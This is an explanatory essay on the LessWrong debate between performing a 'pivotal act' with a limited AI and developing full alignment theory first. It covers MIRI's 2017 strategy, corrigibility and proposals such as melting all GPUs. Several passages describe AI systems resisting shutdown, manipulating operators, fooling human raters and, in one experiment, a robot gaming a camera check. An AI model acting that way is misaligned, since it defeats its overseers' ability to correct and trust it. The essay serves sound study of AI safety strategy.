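# Pivotal acts or long-run alignment theory: the debate on LessWrong

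## What is a pivotal act, and what is the alternative?

In discussions of AI risk, a pivotal act is a single large action that would protect humanity from an AI catastrophe, or at least make a good outcome far more likely. Usually, the idea is that one project builds a powerful AI, tightly restricts it, and uses it only to make sure that nobody else can build an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2015. He writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Most of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and that many AI safety researchers read and write for.

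The debate is between two strategies. One is to carry out a decisive "pivotal act" first, solving only as much of the safety problem as the act requires. The other is to keep working on alignment until someone has a general theory of how to get an AI of any strength to pursue what people intend. Most advocates of a pivotal act also want the theory, but later, once nobody is racing them.

### The basic ideas

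Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and a superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all of it. Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. How hard that is depends a good deal on how much freedom the system will have. Full alignment is the most demanding kind, good enough to let an unrestricted superintelligence act on its own judgment for the long term. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, bases its definition of a solution for superintelligence on two goals, avoiding a loss of control and getting the main benefits. If people never built a superintelligence, they would keep control but miss the benefits, and many pivotal acts would leave them in roughly that position for a while.

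A sovereign, in a typology that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that acts on its own judgment of what is good and accepts no correction. Whoever builds one has to decide what it should want. Yudkowsky's answer is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes as what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were improved in a few other ways. The longer explanation on LessWrong gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. A sensible person brings the lemonade, because the friend would presumably want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. CEV extends that kind of guess to everyone alive and to every question, wherever the answers agree. Its appeal is that it avoids fixing anyone's present opinions into the future. Yudkowsky points out that if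 the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they would have included glorious death in combat.

He also considers CEV far too hard a target for anyone's first AGI. A more modest candidate is a task-directed AGI, which carries out its operators' orders, each small enough to finish with a bounded amount of effort. Told to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops, rather than filling the universe with pink cars. Humans still have to work out which tasks lead to a good future. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, this approach might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", so even its supporters do not expect it to be easy.

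Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Operators of a task-directed AGI depend on it because they must be able to stop a task that is going wrong. Arbital's *Limited AGI* also classes restrictions on an AI's powers as corrigibility, because any agent would want to build such precautions into a helper whose alignment it could not fully trust.

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could destroy the world soon after learning to build AGI. MIRI (2017) explained why it has to end by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that people today can say very little with confidence about what the best future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to lock in one version is likely to make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period in which to improve its judgment and, among other things, solve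 the full alignment problem. That period cannot begin while the next AGI project might kill everyone, so some technology has to end the acute risk period. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was a task-directed AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities for the job. In this scheme, the pivotal act is whatever ends the acute risk period.

### The definition and its guard

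LessWrong writers often use the definition in *Pivotal act*, an entry Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a now-defunct site of explanatory articles. Pivotal acts are "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Few human actions matter on that scale unless they change whether humanity survives or what kind of intelligence shapes the future. Existential catastrophes are the counterpart, events that make a large negative difference a billion years later.

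Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. He worried that they would do so to defend a favourite project after an argument had gone badly for it. Suppose researchers restrict an untrusted AI so that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems they chose in advance. Nobody has found a way to save the world with such a device. Its defenders will be tempted to reply that it would advance mathematics, and that mathematics is relevant to alignment. Both points are true, but the world would be in as much danger as before.

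Grants for "AI safety" create the same temptation, because applicants have a reason to propose work they know they can finish, such as a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment. If anyone doubts its importance, the applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Yudkowsky objects that the paper is only one of a great many inputs, so it hardly changes the odds. He called this a bait and switch, because the applicant appeals to the end of the world and then works on truck drivers' jobs. The guard is therefore also advice about which research to fund.

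He illustrated the distinction by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red if things turn out well and black if they do not. The far more numerous other cards are lesser AIs, such as chess programs and voice assistants. People use these as they are dealt, and the dealing continues until an ace comes up or some special card stops the game. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that changed the aces only from 50% red to 51% red would still be desirable, but the improvement would be too small to count as pivotal. Slowing the deal by 1% would not be pivotal either. A joker that kept every ace from ever appearing would certainly matter in a billion years, though not necessarily for the better, because it would rule out the red aces too.

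An act that raised the odds from 50% to 70% would fall between these numbers, and the entry gives no threshold. Yudkowsky conceded as much, saying that he reasoned about qualities because he doubted that anyone could put solid figures on the effect of each intervention. If small gains add up, eighty cards worth one percentage point each would raise the odds as much as the card that turns 10% into 90%. Whether they do add up is one of the things the two sides disagree about.

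Arbital's most detailed example is a limited AI that can build advanced nanotechnology but can't model human minds in much detail. It builds a device that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as simulations at 10,000 times normal speed, so an hour outside gives each of them more than a year to think. This would not save the world by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. It counts as pivotal because the simulations would not exist without the AI, and because decades or centuries of unhurried work could make the difference between an AI that achieves nearly everything of value and one that achieves nothing. Another example is a limited AGI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, preferably for a limited time and with an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

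Curing cancer would do a lot of good, but it is not a pivotal act because it would leave the alignment problem unchanged. The same is true of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky counted a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case. He gave no reason, but presumably such a government would hold AGI back only while it stayed competent and in power.

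A pivotal act doesn't have to involve AI by definition, and some people have looked for a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which are safe but won't end the acute risk period. He thought the central question about limited AI was whether any act is big enough to be pivotal but narrow enough to make the AI that performs it much safer to build.

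### How the meaning shifted

At first, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips, the stock example of a powerful machine with a worthless goal, would have been as pivotal as one that saved everyone. This left researchers without a precise term for the good events alone. By late 2021 they had narrowed the word to events that ensure a good outcome or make one far more likely, and Arbital's text changed to match.

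The narrowing came just as the term was reaching a much larger audience. In November 2021 LessWrong began publishing long conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. The first, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, was about the difficulty of alignment. It remains the highest-scoring post on *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's list of posts on the topic, with 261 points and 152 comments. A LessWrong moderator with the user name Raemon, who had first heard people discuss pivotal acts in 2020, had the impression that many readers learned the phrase from context in these conversations and never looked up the definition.

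In June 2022, Raemon wrote *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* to object that people were using the phrase for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. The looser sense is still in use. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, a glossary entry on AISafety.info, describes the typical pivotal act as a unilateral use of powerful AI, usually to delay AI progress, for instance by systematically destroying computing hardware. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a critique of the whole approach, refers to "a single, large world-changing act". Yudkowsky's definition includes neither "unilateral" nor "single", and a good deal of the later disagreement comes from readers who assume one or both.

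One commenter under Raemon's post gave the clearest explanation of why a delay of ten or twenty years might not qualify as a pivotal act. The commenter argued that a delay can be pivotal if someone pairs it with a plan for using the time. If a second plan would secure the future provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough. Without a second plan, the delay has to last for as long as people turn out to need. The commenter preferred an open-ended delay, because forecasts such as "we will manage this very new thing within so many years" tend to fail. Raemon had raised the point about delays in person with people who used the term loosely, and it seemed new to them. Another commenter offered both a delay and a plan, which was to delay AGI by ten years and spend that time on alignment, which ought to be much easier once people know what AGI looks like.

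Not everyone accepted the guard on the term's meaning. One reader gave up on the Arbital entry partway through, suspecting that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reported were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That seems a reasonable guess about how settled the vocabulary was. Raemon replied that the phrase was in circulation only because Yudkowsky thought the concept worth naming, so it would be odd to refuse to find out what he meant by it. Another critic wanted to drop the term, arguing that it draws an artificial line between possible actions, encourages people to dream up heroics, and assumes that many small changes do not add up. Raemon had some sympathy with this, and thought people who dislike the concept should stop using the word rather than change its meaning. But any plan still has to get humanity out of the acute risk period, and plenty of plans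 that sound vaguely helpful would not do it even if people carried out all of them.

*Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (Johannes Mayer, 2023) addresses another confusion, the assumption that "pivotal act" means "use AGI to take over the world". Mayer defines a pivotal act as one that takes humanity out of the danger zone and into a position from which it can flourish. A global institution that regulated AI effectively would count, and so would eating ten bananas in sixty seconds, if that somehow kept a misaligned AGI from ever appearing. Mayer accepts that making sure nobody anywhere builds a misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control over the world, even if it is done through regulation. But that control can be distributed. Mayer imagines an article so clear and infectious that everyone who read it came to understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident,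 which would spread the control among its readers.

The replies to Mayer show how much a plan must include to count as a pivotal act. One commenter pointed out that the canonical example was missing, an AI that melts all the world's GPUs (the chips that AI runs on) and then shuts itself down. Another replied that this would not be pivotal, because people would make more GPUs. The AI would have to keep melting them, this commenter argued, and either win governments over or withstand their attempts to stop it. People would also have to be able to stop it once they knew how to build aligned AI, or humanity would lose most of the value of the future.

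Someone else objected to the word "act", arguing that if AI takes months or longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, many actions by people and machines could gradually reduce the risk. Mayer replied that any sequence of actions can be called one act, and that uploading a human already takes many steps. In Mayer's view, what matters is that the whole sequence saves the world with very high probability.

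This rescues the definition but makes it too broad to separate one strategy from another. A patient programme of a hundred small reforms would be a pivotal act on Mayer's terms if it worked. Both sides would welcome an event that made a large positive difference a billion years from now. Critics of pivotal acts mostly object to something narrower, a project that sets out to perform the decisive act itself, with its own AI.

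The vocabulary has changed little since Mayer's post, and interest in it on LessWrong has faded. Raemon's post got 128 points and Mayer's got 41. The seven posts from 2024 and 2025 on the forum's list each got 12 or fewer, including one from August 2025 whose title was a call to think about the pivotal act again.

### Act first or theory first

Yudkowsky did not always put the pivotal act first. Under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up to MIRI's 2017 text, a reader named Issa described how the institute had moved from a one-step view, "build a Sovereign", to a two-step view in which a task-directed AGI comes before the sovereign. Issa added that MIRI had never explained the switch. The discussion of CEV on LessWrong explains it at least partly. If AGI is twenty years away or less, it seems wiser to plan for a task-directed AGI and a relatively simple pivotal act.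 CEV then becomes something everyone can agree in advance to try next, perhaps with their second AI. MIRI argued for the same order on the grounds that irreversible decisions about the long-term future will probably turn out catastrophically bad if people make them under strong time pressure.

People who would put the theory first doubt that aligning an AI for one act can be cleanly separated from developing that theory. Yudkowsky himself noted on Arbital that most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities, and that pursuing even a limited goal safely can raise very complicated questions about what people value. If that is true of every task big enough to be pivotal, a project trying to align an AI for one act may find that it needs most of the theory anyway and has less time to develop it.

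In practice the same people often worked on both. In 2017 MIRI's researchers spent much of their effort on abstract problems, such as how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. This work was meant to help whoever built AGI choose a design they could understand and align. MIRI was not trying to build an AGI itself, task-directed or otherwise. *Two clarifications* explained that some readers had mistaken the chain from minimal AGI to stable period for MIRI's own plan, when it described what would least surprise MIRI if the world came through safely.

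MIRI's leaders have since moved further in the same direction. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quoted a footnote on the views of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then two of the institute's most senior figures. Both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They hoped for worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop human intelligence enhancement or uploading, after which smarter people could work out alignment. Alignment theory still comes second, as it did in 2017, but the first step is now an international halt instead of a task-directed AGI.

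## Why might one limited act be easier than solving alignment in full?

An AI that has to do one job needs only enough alignment for that job, while an AI that runs the long-term future unsupervised has to be right about nearly everything. The case for a pivotal act depends mainly on this comparison. MIRI also relied on it in 2017, when it reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to something people could work on immediately.

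### MIRI's eight conditions

The result was a chain of eight conditions, each of which MIRI thought the one before it would need:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, humanity has a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgment, and to solve full alignment.
3. Before the stable period can start, someone ends the acute risk period.
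4. They end it with some technology that reduces the risk.
5. They get this technology in time by having a task-directed AGI do a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs.
6. The AGI is a "minimal aligned AGI", with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
7. The project that builds it has a big enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety (7a), and its developers understand how the system solves problems (7b).
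8. Leading researchers steer early on towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI focused its own research on the eighth condition. It did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them without delays of several years, so they would have to choose the design with alignment in mind from the start.

The fifth condition introduces the limited act. It depends on MIRI's forecast that AGI would arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. MIRI also thought that if early AGIs can be used safely at all, a project could safely automate the few jobs required. Whether they can be used safely is very uncertain, and the last three conditions describe what safe use would require. For 7a, MIRI wanted a project with tight security, a policy of keeping its research private, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to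 the common good, among other things. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that "trustworthy" meant, for instance, that non-technical managers would not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI believed that no existing project met the whole standard.

This chain was only MIRI's main scenario. MIRI also saw other, less likely paths to a good outcome, and said the world should put some resources into them.

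### Minimal does not mean minimally aligned

At least two readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy. Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications*, explaining that "minimal" describes the system's capabilities. Developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety. They should also leave out every capability the job doesn't require, because each one adds alignment work and another thing that can go wrong.

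Bensinger did not think keeping an AI weak could make up for poor design. He thought a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turned out much smarter than intended. One reader asked about a project that kept its AI well below the level of intelligence at which it expected an unsolved problem to appear. Bensinger replied that a project relying heavily on this approach for its first AGI was probably in a really bad state. He had more hope for an AI that never tries to solve the problems its developers want left alone than for one that tries and fails because it lacks the hardware.

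Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives several reasons why an AI that carries out tasks might be safer than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean when it notices that an instruction is ambiguous. Its tasks are limited in scope, so developers can limit its powers too. Describing a safe way to do one valuable thing might also be simpler than describing everything that people value.

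It is hard to say how much simpler a limited task would be, because even a silly one comes with many requirements. Arbital's example is to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing more. The AI must not paint everything to be sure of catching every car, or use white paint because it is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. It must not run anyone over or choose a poisonous paint. If its makers have told it to keep its impact low, it must not do so by altering people's brains so that nobody notices their car has changed colour. If someone presses the abort button while it is building nanomachines, the nanomachines must stop too. Several of these requirements are about what people value, so limiting the task reduces the problem of getting an AI to respect human values but does not remove it.

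It is also hard to leave capabilities out. As Arbital points out, an AGI would not have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that developers could build to different strengths. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that learns to drive red cars. Whatever makes it good at that also makes it good at driving blue cars. Its developers can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't keep it from having the ability.

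### The least dangerous thinking

If extra capabilities add danger, a project should choose an act that requires as few dangerous capabilities as possible. Arbital's *Minimality principle* advises the builders of the first AGI to have it carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking the plan requires from the AI, so a plan that looks mild to an outsider may still require some of the most dangerous thinking.

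Ngo proposed a pivotal act that looks mild, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this would require an extremely well-aligned AI, and that anyone able to do it safely should perform some easier act first. He hoped that, if humanity survived at all, it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanotechnology. That is also lethally dangerous, but he thought it less dangerous than having an AI solve alignment, which seems to require the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that understands those subjects well is close to thinking of ways to build a successor or manipulate its operators.

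Ngo wasn't convinced, because solving intellectual problems seemed safer to him than achieving outcomes in the world. He also thought an AI trained mainly to make predictions might lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its developers call the task. He expected 98% of any alignment method that worked in practice to consist of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and the other 2% to consist of letting it think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone.

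The same principle applies inside the AI. If it is risky for an AI to look for a solution using strategies from every field it knows, its designers might have it do routine work within one field at a time. Searches across all fields would be rare, visible to the programmers, and allowed only with explicit permission.

Melting all the world's GPUs, the best-known example of a pivotal act, fits this principle poorly, as Yudkowsky said when he used it. Self-replicating nanomachines would have to find every GPU in a complicated open world while leaving everything else alone, which would take an enormous amount of alignment work. He chose the example to show roughly how powerful an act would have to be. He had an easier one in mind but did not name it because it was just as unacceptable politically. This weakens the case for a pivotal act. Its main advocate won't describe the easiest one he knows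 of, so other people can't check how much alignment it would need.

### Strawberries and human values

MIRI's researchers use another example to show how much alignment they think is enough. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes technology that nobody has, so the AI must be very capable. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers can evidently direct it. If it then stops, it is corrigible, or at least understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

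In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Bensinger said that aligning an AI for the strawberry task seemed vastly easier than aligning one to carry out CEV. He also thought the task was similar in difficulty and kind to what an AGI would have to do to stop humanity from killing itself with other AGIs. If people knew how to align an AI to this standard, he thought humanity would have double-digit odds of surviving and flourishing, though people would still have to build the AI and use it.

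Bensinger was arguing with a commenter who wanted researchers to work on CEV directly. The commenter hoped they would finish the theory before AGI arrived and spread it widely, so that whoever built the first AGI would know what to do with it. Bensinger said he could imagine endorsing that plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he put most of his probability on it being more like 8 or 25 years away. He also expected CEV to require decades of experience with working AGIs, because the early ones would have bugs and limitations.

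The commenter called the estimate of decades a guess and pointed out that AI could help complete the theory. Bensinger agreed, but said people would already need a good deal of alignment to trust what the AI told them. I think this is his best argument, because it means the more limited kind of alignment is useful even to someone who cares only about CEV. He added that a successful act would not force anyone to wait, so people could go ahead with CEV if it turned out to be quick.

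Bensinger conceded that strawberry-grade alignment would probably be much more brittle than the kind needed for CEV. It works only if the operators pick exactly the right tasks and procedures, so their judgment has to make up for what the AI lacks.

Another critic on LessWrong doubted that the strawberry task was a good test. About 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about human life might well refuse to stand by after copying the strawberry. An aligned AI could fail the test, and passing it might be harder than anything humanity needs. The critic thought it would be far easier to train an AI that makes lots of dogs, because humans show that a mind can come to care about dogs, while nobody has seen a mind that wants to copy a strawberry and then stop.

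Bensinger replied that the task resembled the pivotal acts he found most promising. He also explained that "nothing else" was less strict than it sounded, since the AI could use a roomful of resources, or a football stadium's worth, as long as it didn't steer the wider world. His reply answers the complaint that the rules are unclear, but not the complaint that stopping may be unnatural for a capable mind, which Yudkowsky largely agrees with.

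### Two routes, both of which may fail

Developers can aim for a sovereign or for a corrigible AI, the kind that a limited act needs. In point 24 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that neither approach works. He thought a sovereign was out of reach because what people really value is too complicated to teach an AI on the first try. A corrigible AI doesn't have to learn all of that, but nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, since, in his words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Training it to accept being shut down therefore means training it against a conclusion that its general reasoning keeps producing.

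He compared this to taking a system that has worked out the general rules of arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer throughout training, but it would very likely stop on new problems far from its training problems, and a pivotal act is that kind of problem. MIRI had looked for a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without actively trying to cause the shutdown, and had not found a coherent one.

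In 2022 Yudkowsky still rated corrigibility as less unworkable than CEV, but "lethally unworkable", so by then his case for the limited act was only that it was the less hopeless choice. He also warned that people can persuade themselves that alignment is easy by confusing the two routes. When they hear that human values are too complicated to teach, they can answer that the AI will have an off switch, and when they hear why the off switch might fail, they can answer that the AI will want what people want.

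He would have accepted an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought practically all of the difficulty was in getting the risk that everyone dies below near-certainty, and that reducing it from there to under 5% would take only slightly more effort. If he was right, researchers can leave the finer questions about human values until later.

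### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The main benefit of a limited act would be more time to solve alignment. Arbital gives the example of uploading fifty researchers. At 10,000 times normal speed, they would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year.

Half a million ordinary people working for a year would match that total, but each could follow a line of thought for only a year, while each of the fifty would have 10,000 years. This matters if some problems take one person a long time no matter how many colleagues help. One of the fifty could complete thirty years of study in about 26 hours.

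Experiments would not speed up in the same way. The researchers would wait 27 years of their own time for a computer run that takes a day, unless their machines became faster too. The arrangement therefore suits theory much better than trial and error.

The AI in this example may also be unable to stay within its limits. Its makers don't allow it to model human minds in much detail, and it has to work out how to build the scanner without simulating whole brains as test cases. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that an emulation requires both a scan of how a particular brain is wired and knowledge of the rules by which neurons compute and how those rules change over time. An AI that works out those rules is getting close to the detailed modelling of minds that it is supposed to avoid. Arbital's own list of existential catastrophes includes a detailed brain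 scan that reveals the brain's algorithms and soon leads to an unaligned AI modelled on them.

One LessWrong commenter doubted that so much extra research would help. The commenter thought it at least as plausible that the faster researchers would produce nothing useful, or something useful that everyone else ignored.

AI agents already do a little of what the uploads would do. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on the problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, and closed 23% of the performance gap. Copies of Claude then did 800 hours of research in five days and closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. In five days, Arbital's fifty uploads would do almost 7,000 years of work. The training problem had a score that showed whether an idea worked, and more research hours help less if nobody can tell which results are right.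 Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no similar score can reliably show whether a superintelligence's output is aligned, because some outputs would fool the people doing the scoring.

### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how much the word "easier" leaves open. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody in the debate has measured them. Let *a* be the chance that developers align an AI well enough for the task, *s* the chance that the act is then sufficient, and *w* the chance that people use the time well. The chance that the whole plan works is

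*a* × *s* × *w*

where *s* assumes that the AI is aligned, and *w* assumes that the act was sufficient. Let *f* be the chance of achieving full alignment in time without an act.

| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Limited act, with *a* = 0.10, *s* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Full alignment, pessimistic case | 0.02 |
| Full alignment, more optimistic case | 0.05 |

In both the pessimistic and the more optimistic case, *a* is larger than *f*, so it is "easier" to align an AI for one task than to align it in full. But the act is the better bet only in the pessimistic case. With these values of *s* and *w*, *a* has to be more than 2.5 times *f* for the act to be the better bet.

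Bensinger's remark about double-digit odds gives a rough value for part of the same formula. He thought that if people knew how to align an AI for the strawberry task, they would have at least a 10% chance of a good outcome, so *s* × *w* would be roughly 0.1 or more. At the bottom of that range, *a* has to be more than ten times *f*. He and Yudkowsky could accept this because they think full alignment is much harder than task alignment. Someone who thinks task alignment is only two or three times as likely to succeed should prefer to work on full alignment.

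The factors also affect one another. A more thorough act is more likely to be sufficient but probably needs a more capable AI, which is harder to align. If raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 cut *a* from 0.10 to 0.05, the product would fall from 0.04 to 0.036. The minimality principle is to handle this trade-off by finding an act that is just big enough and then making the AI's part in it as safe as possible.

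*f* also has hidden factors. The theory has to be correct and ready in time, and whoever builds the first powerful AGI has to use it. The two routes also partly overlap, as Bensinger expected that anyone who solved strawberry alignment would have made a lot of headway towards CEV.

### Might human values be the easier target?

Some researchers doubt even that *a* is larger than *f*. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) that "the utility function of a given agent", a mathematical description of what the agent wants, is a natural concept and so should have a fairly short mathematical definition. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not natural in this sense, because "undesirable" is a very complex concept. CEV might therefore be the easier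 target.

Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and anyone knew what it was, there would be no need for CEV. He said people would have to work out what humans want in situations far outside their data, which could come only from AIs weak enough to be safe. They could not rely on human raters to check the result, because a powerful AI could fool the raters or take them apart. He thought training a dangerously intelligent system to pursue what humans want would be much harder than training it to be corrigible.

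Kosoy's proposal for this was PreDCA. The AI would look for programs that behaved like agents and were running in the universe before anyone switched it on, including human minds, and would work out what those programs wanted. It would gain nothing by taking humans apart afterwards, because that couldn't change what had been running before. Kosoy admitted that it is hard to define which programs are "running" and which are "agents", but thought her theory could do so at least roughly.

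Bensinger then conceded that corrigibility might be harder than CEV, though he still believed that a task-directed AGI was easier. He could not imagine anyone getting CEV fully working within a few months or years of learning to build AGI, which is all the time there would be without an act to gain more. He also feared that getting CEV 95% right could produce an AI with a slightly wrong picture of human values, which could cause suffering on an enormous scale. He thought this much less likely with an AI that knew only about strawberries and had no model of its operators.

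Kosoy answered that the work should happen earlier. She pictured researchers making a lot of progress on alignment before anyone knows how to build AGI, by assuming that algorithms with certain properties exist and asking how to align an AGI made from them. The main obstacle she saw was that, if AGI comes from deep learning, researchers may not know how to apply such a theory because they don't understand what deep learning is doing. Every leading AI system since then has come from deep learning, so her approach now depends heavily on researchers gaining that understanding.

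Another commenter in the thread argued that nobody could define "limited impact" or "corrigible" without a lot of information about human values, such as which changes to the world people care about. Bensinger suggested that developers might get around this by restricting what the AI thinks about, for example to structures smaller than ten micrometres, or to events inside one particular five-cubic-foot volume of space. They would then need to teach it much less about what people mean by a large impact.

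The commenter objected that an AI building nanotechnology inside a small cube while ignoring everything outside it could still release as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows, but he had in mind one only slightly smarter than people, working in Antarctica or perhaps on the Moon while humans watched for side effects. Accidental waste is easier to guard against than a plan, because it isn't designed to escape notice. He admitted that he did not know what research would let people restrict an AI's thoughts in this way.

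Kosoy prefers value learning but still thinks humanity needs protection from unaligned AI. In a later review of the debate, she suggested replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", meaning an aligned AI capable enough to help protect the world from unaligned ones. She complained that melting all GPUs takes the corrigible route for granted, when she considers learning human values more promising. An AI that had learned those values could still end the acute risk period.

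Another LessWrong writer raised a narrower objection, about specifying the act formally. To shut down dangerous AI projects, an AI has to know what a GPU is, what an AI lab is, and what counts as shutting one down. The writer thought defining these formally might be more complex than defining a good goal for a superintelligence, at least judging by the only formal proposal for such a goal they knew of. Someone replied that there might be a stage at which people could safely use a superintelligence for something as simple as melting GPUs, but not for anything more subtle. The writer later decided that the real disagreement was about what the first safe superintelligence would look like, and would support using task-directed AIs for pivotal acts if they proved the most feasible kind.

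The objection is strongest if someone has to write the AI's goal as a formula. Developers of trained systems don't write a definition of a GPU, because the system learns the concept from its data. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* similarly argues that if an AI's only goal is to follow instructions, its makers don't have to specify human values precisely, and the AI can help them keep it aligned as it becomes smarter. A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems would also have left most of them to learning. Humans would reject plans with huge side effects until the AI learned to avoid such plans itself.

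That still leaves the problem of getting the AI to pursue the goal itself rather than the appearance of it. In an experiment described in the same comments, researchers showed a robot how to put a block in a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block far from the slot, but in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The researchers seem to have fixed this by giving the robot the positions of its joints. They could see what had gone wrong and try again, which a project performing a pivotal act might not be able to do.

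## Could a weak AI, or no AI, be enough?

The case for a limited act assumes that the act needs an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. LessWrong user Michael Soareverix questioned this in a short post from July 2024, *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?*. Soareverix thought something far less advanced than superhuman AGI might be enough to halt AI development worldwide, and that a tool built for the purpose might not be capable of anything worse. Soareverix added that if alignment turned out to be impossible, such an act could be humanity's best protection, and asked why people in AI safety discussed the idea so little.

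LessWrong readers gave the post 2 points and wrote four comments. The score is weak evidence about the idea itself, because the post was brief and its example was an act of sabotage, which many readers would not want to encourage in public.

Soareverix had posted a more ambitious version two years earlier, in July 2022. *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, which has a score of 0, described an AI that could do only one thing, such as engineering or persuasion, but did it better than any human. A single person would use it to hold back AGI until someone solved alignment. One reader replied that each of these tools would really be a superintelligent AGI, because nobody can persuade the whole world without solving many kinds of problems in pursuit of a goal. The reader added that training would give such a system values of some kind, since values help an agent act effectively,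 and that it would end up with other values if its developers didn't supply good ones. Another objection was that developers would need to solve value alignment anyway, to keep the specialised AI from killing them, and that they were more likely to solve it if they worked on it directly.

Soareverix concluded that an AI this narrow and this powerful probably could not exist. The 2024 post avoids this objection by giving the AI much less to do, but that makes it harder to explain why people would need the AI.

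### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky had already turned that difficulty into a general argument in *AGI Ruin*. Other AI developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If people are able to stop them, they can do it now without an AI. If people are not able to, the AI has to work out something that people could not, and an AI that can do that is not weak enough for its weakness to make it safe. He concluded that there are no pivotal weak acts.

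A "weak" AI here means one that is "passively safe": it could not do serious harm even if nobody had aligned it. Yudkowsky's example of passive safety is a sponge. He compared an AGI in the middle of a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as engineers maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. Such an AGI could kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and its builders would be relying on having designed it not to.

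He also ruled out training a weak AI on harmless tasks and then using the same skills to save the world. Developers can let an AI attempt a task millions of times if each failure does little harm. They couldn't make a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice. Both the AI's abilities and its alignment would therefore have to carry over from the practice problems to a very different one.

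Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, disputed this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expected the first AIs capable of very large technical projects to learn small tasks with quick feedback. Large teams, mostly human at first, would then combine those skills. If he is right, no single system has to get all the way from practice tasks to a pivotal act. This doesn't show that a weak pivotal act is possible, though, because a team that can do things no human team can do is dangerous as a whole, even if each member is weak.

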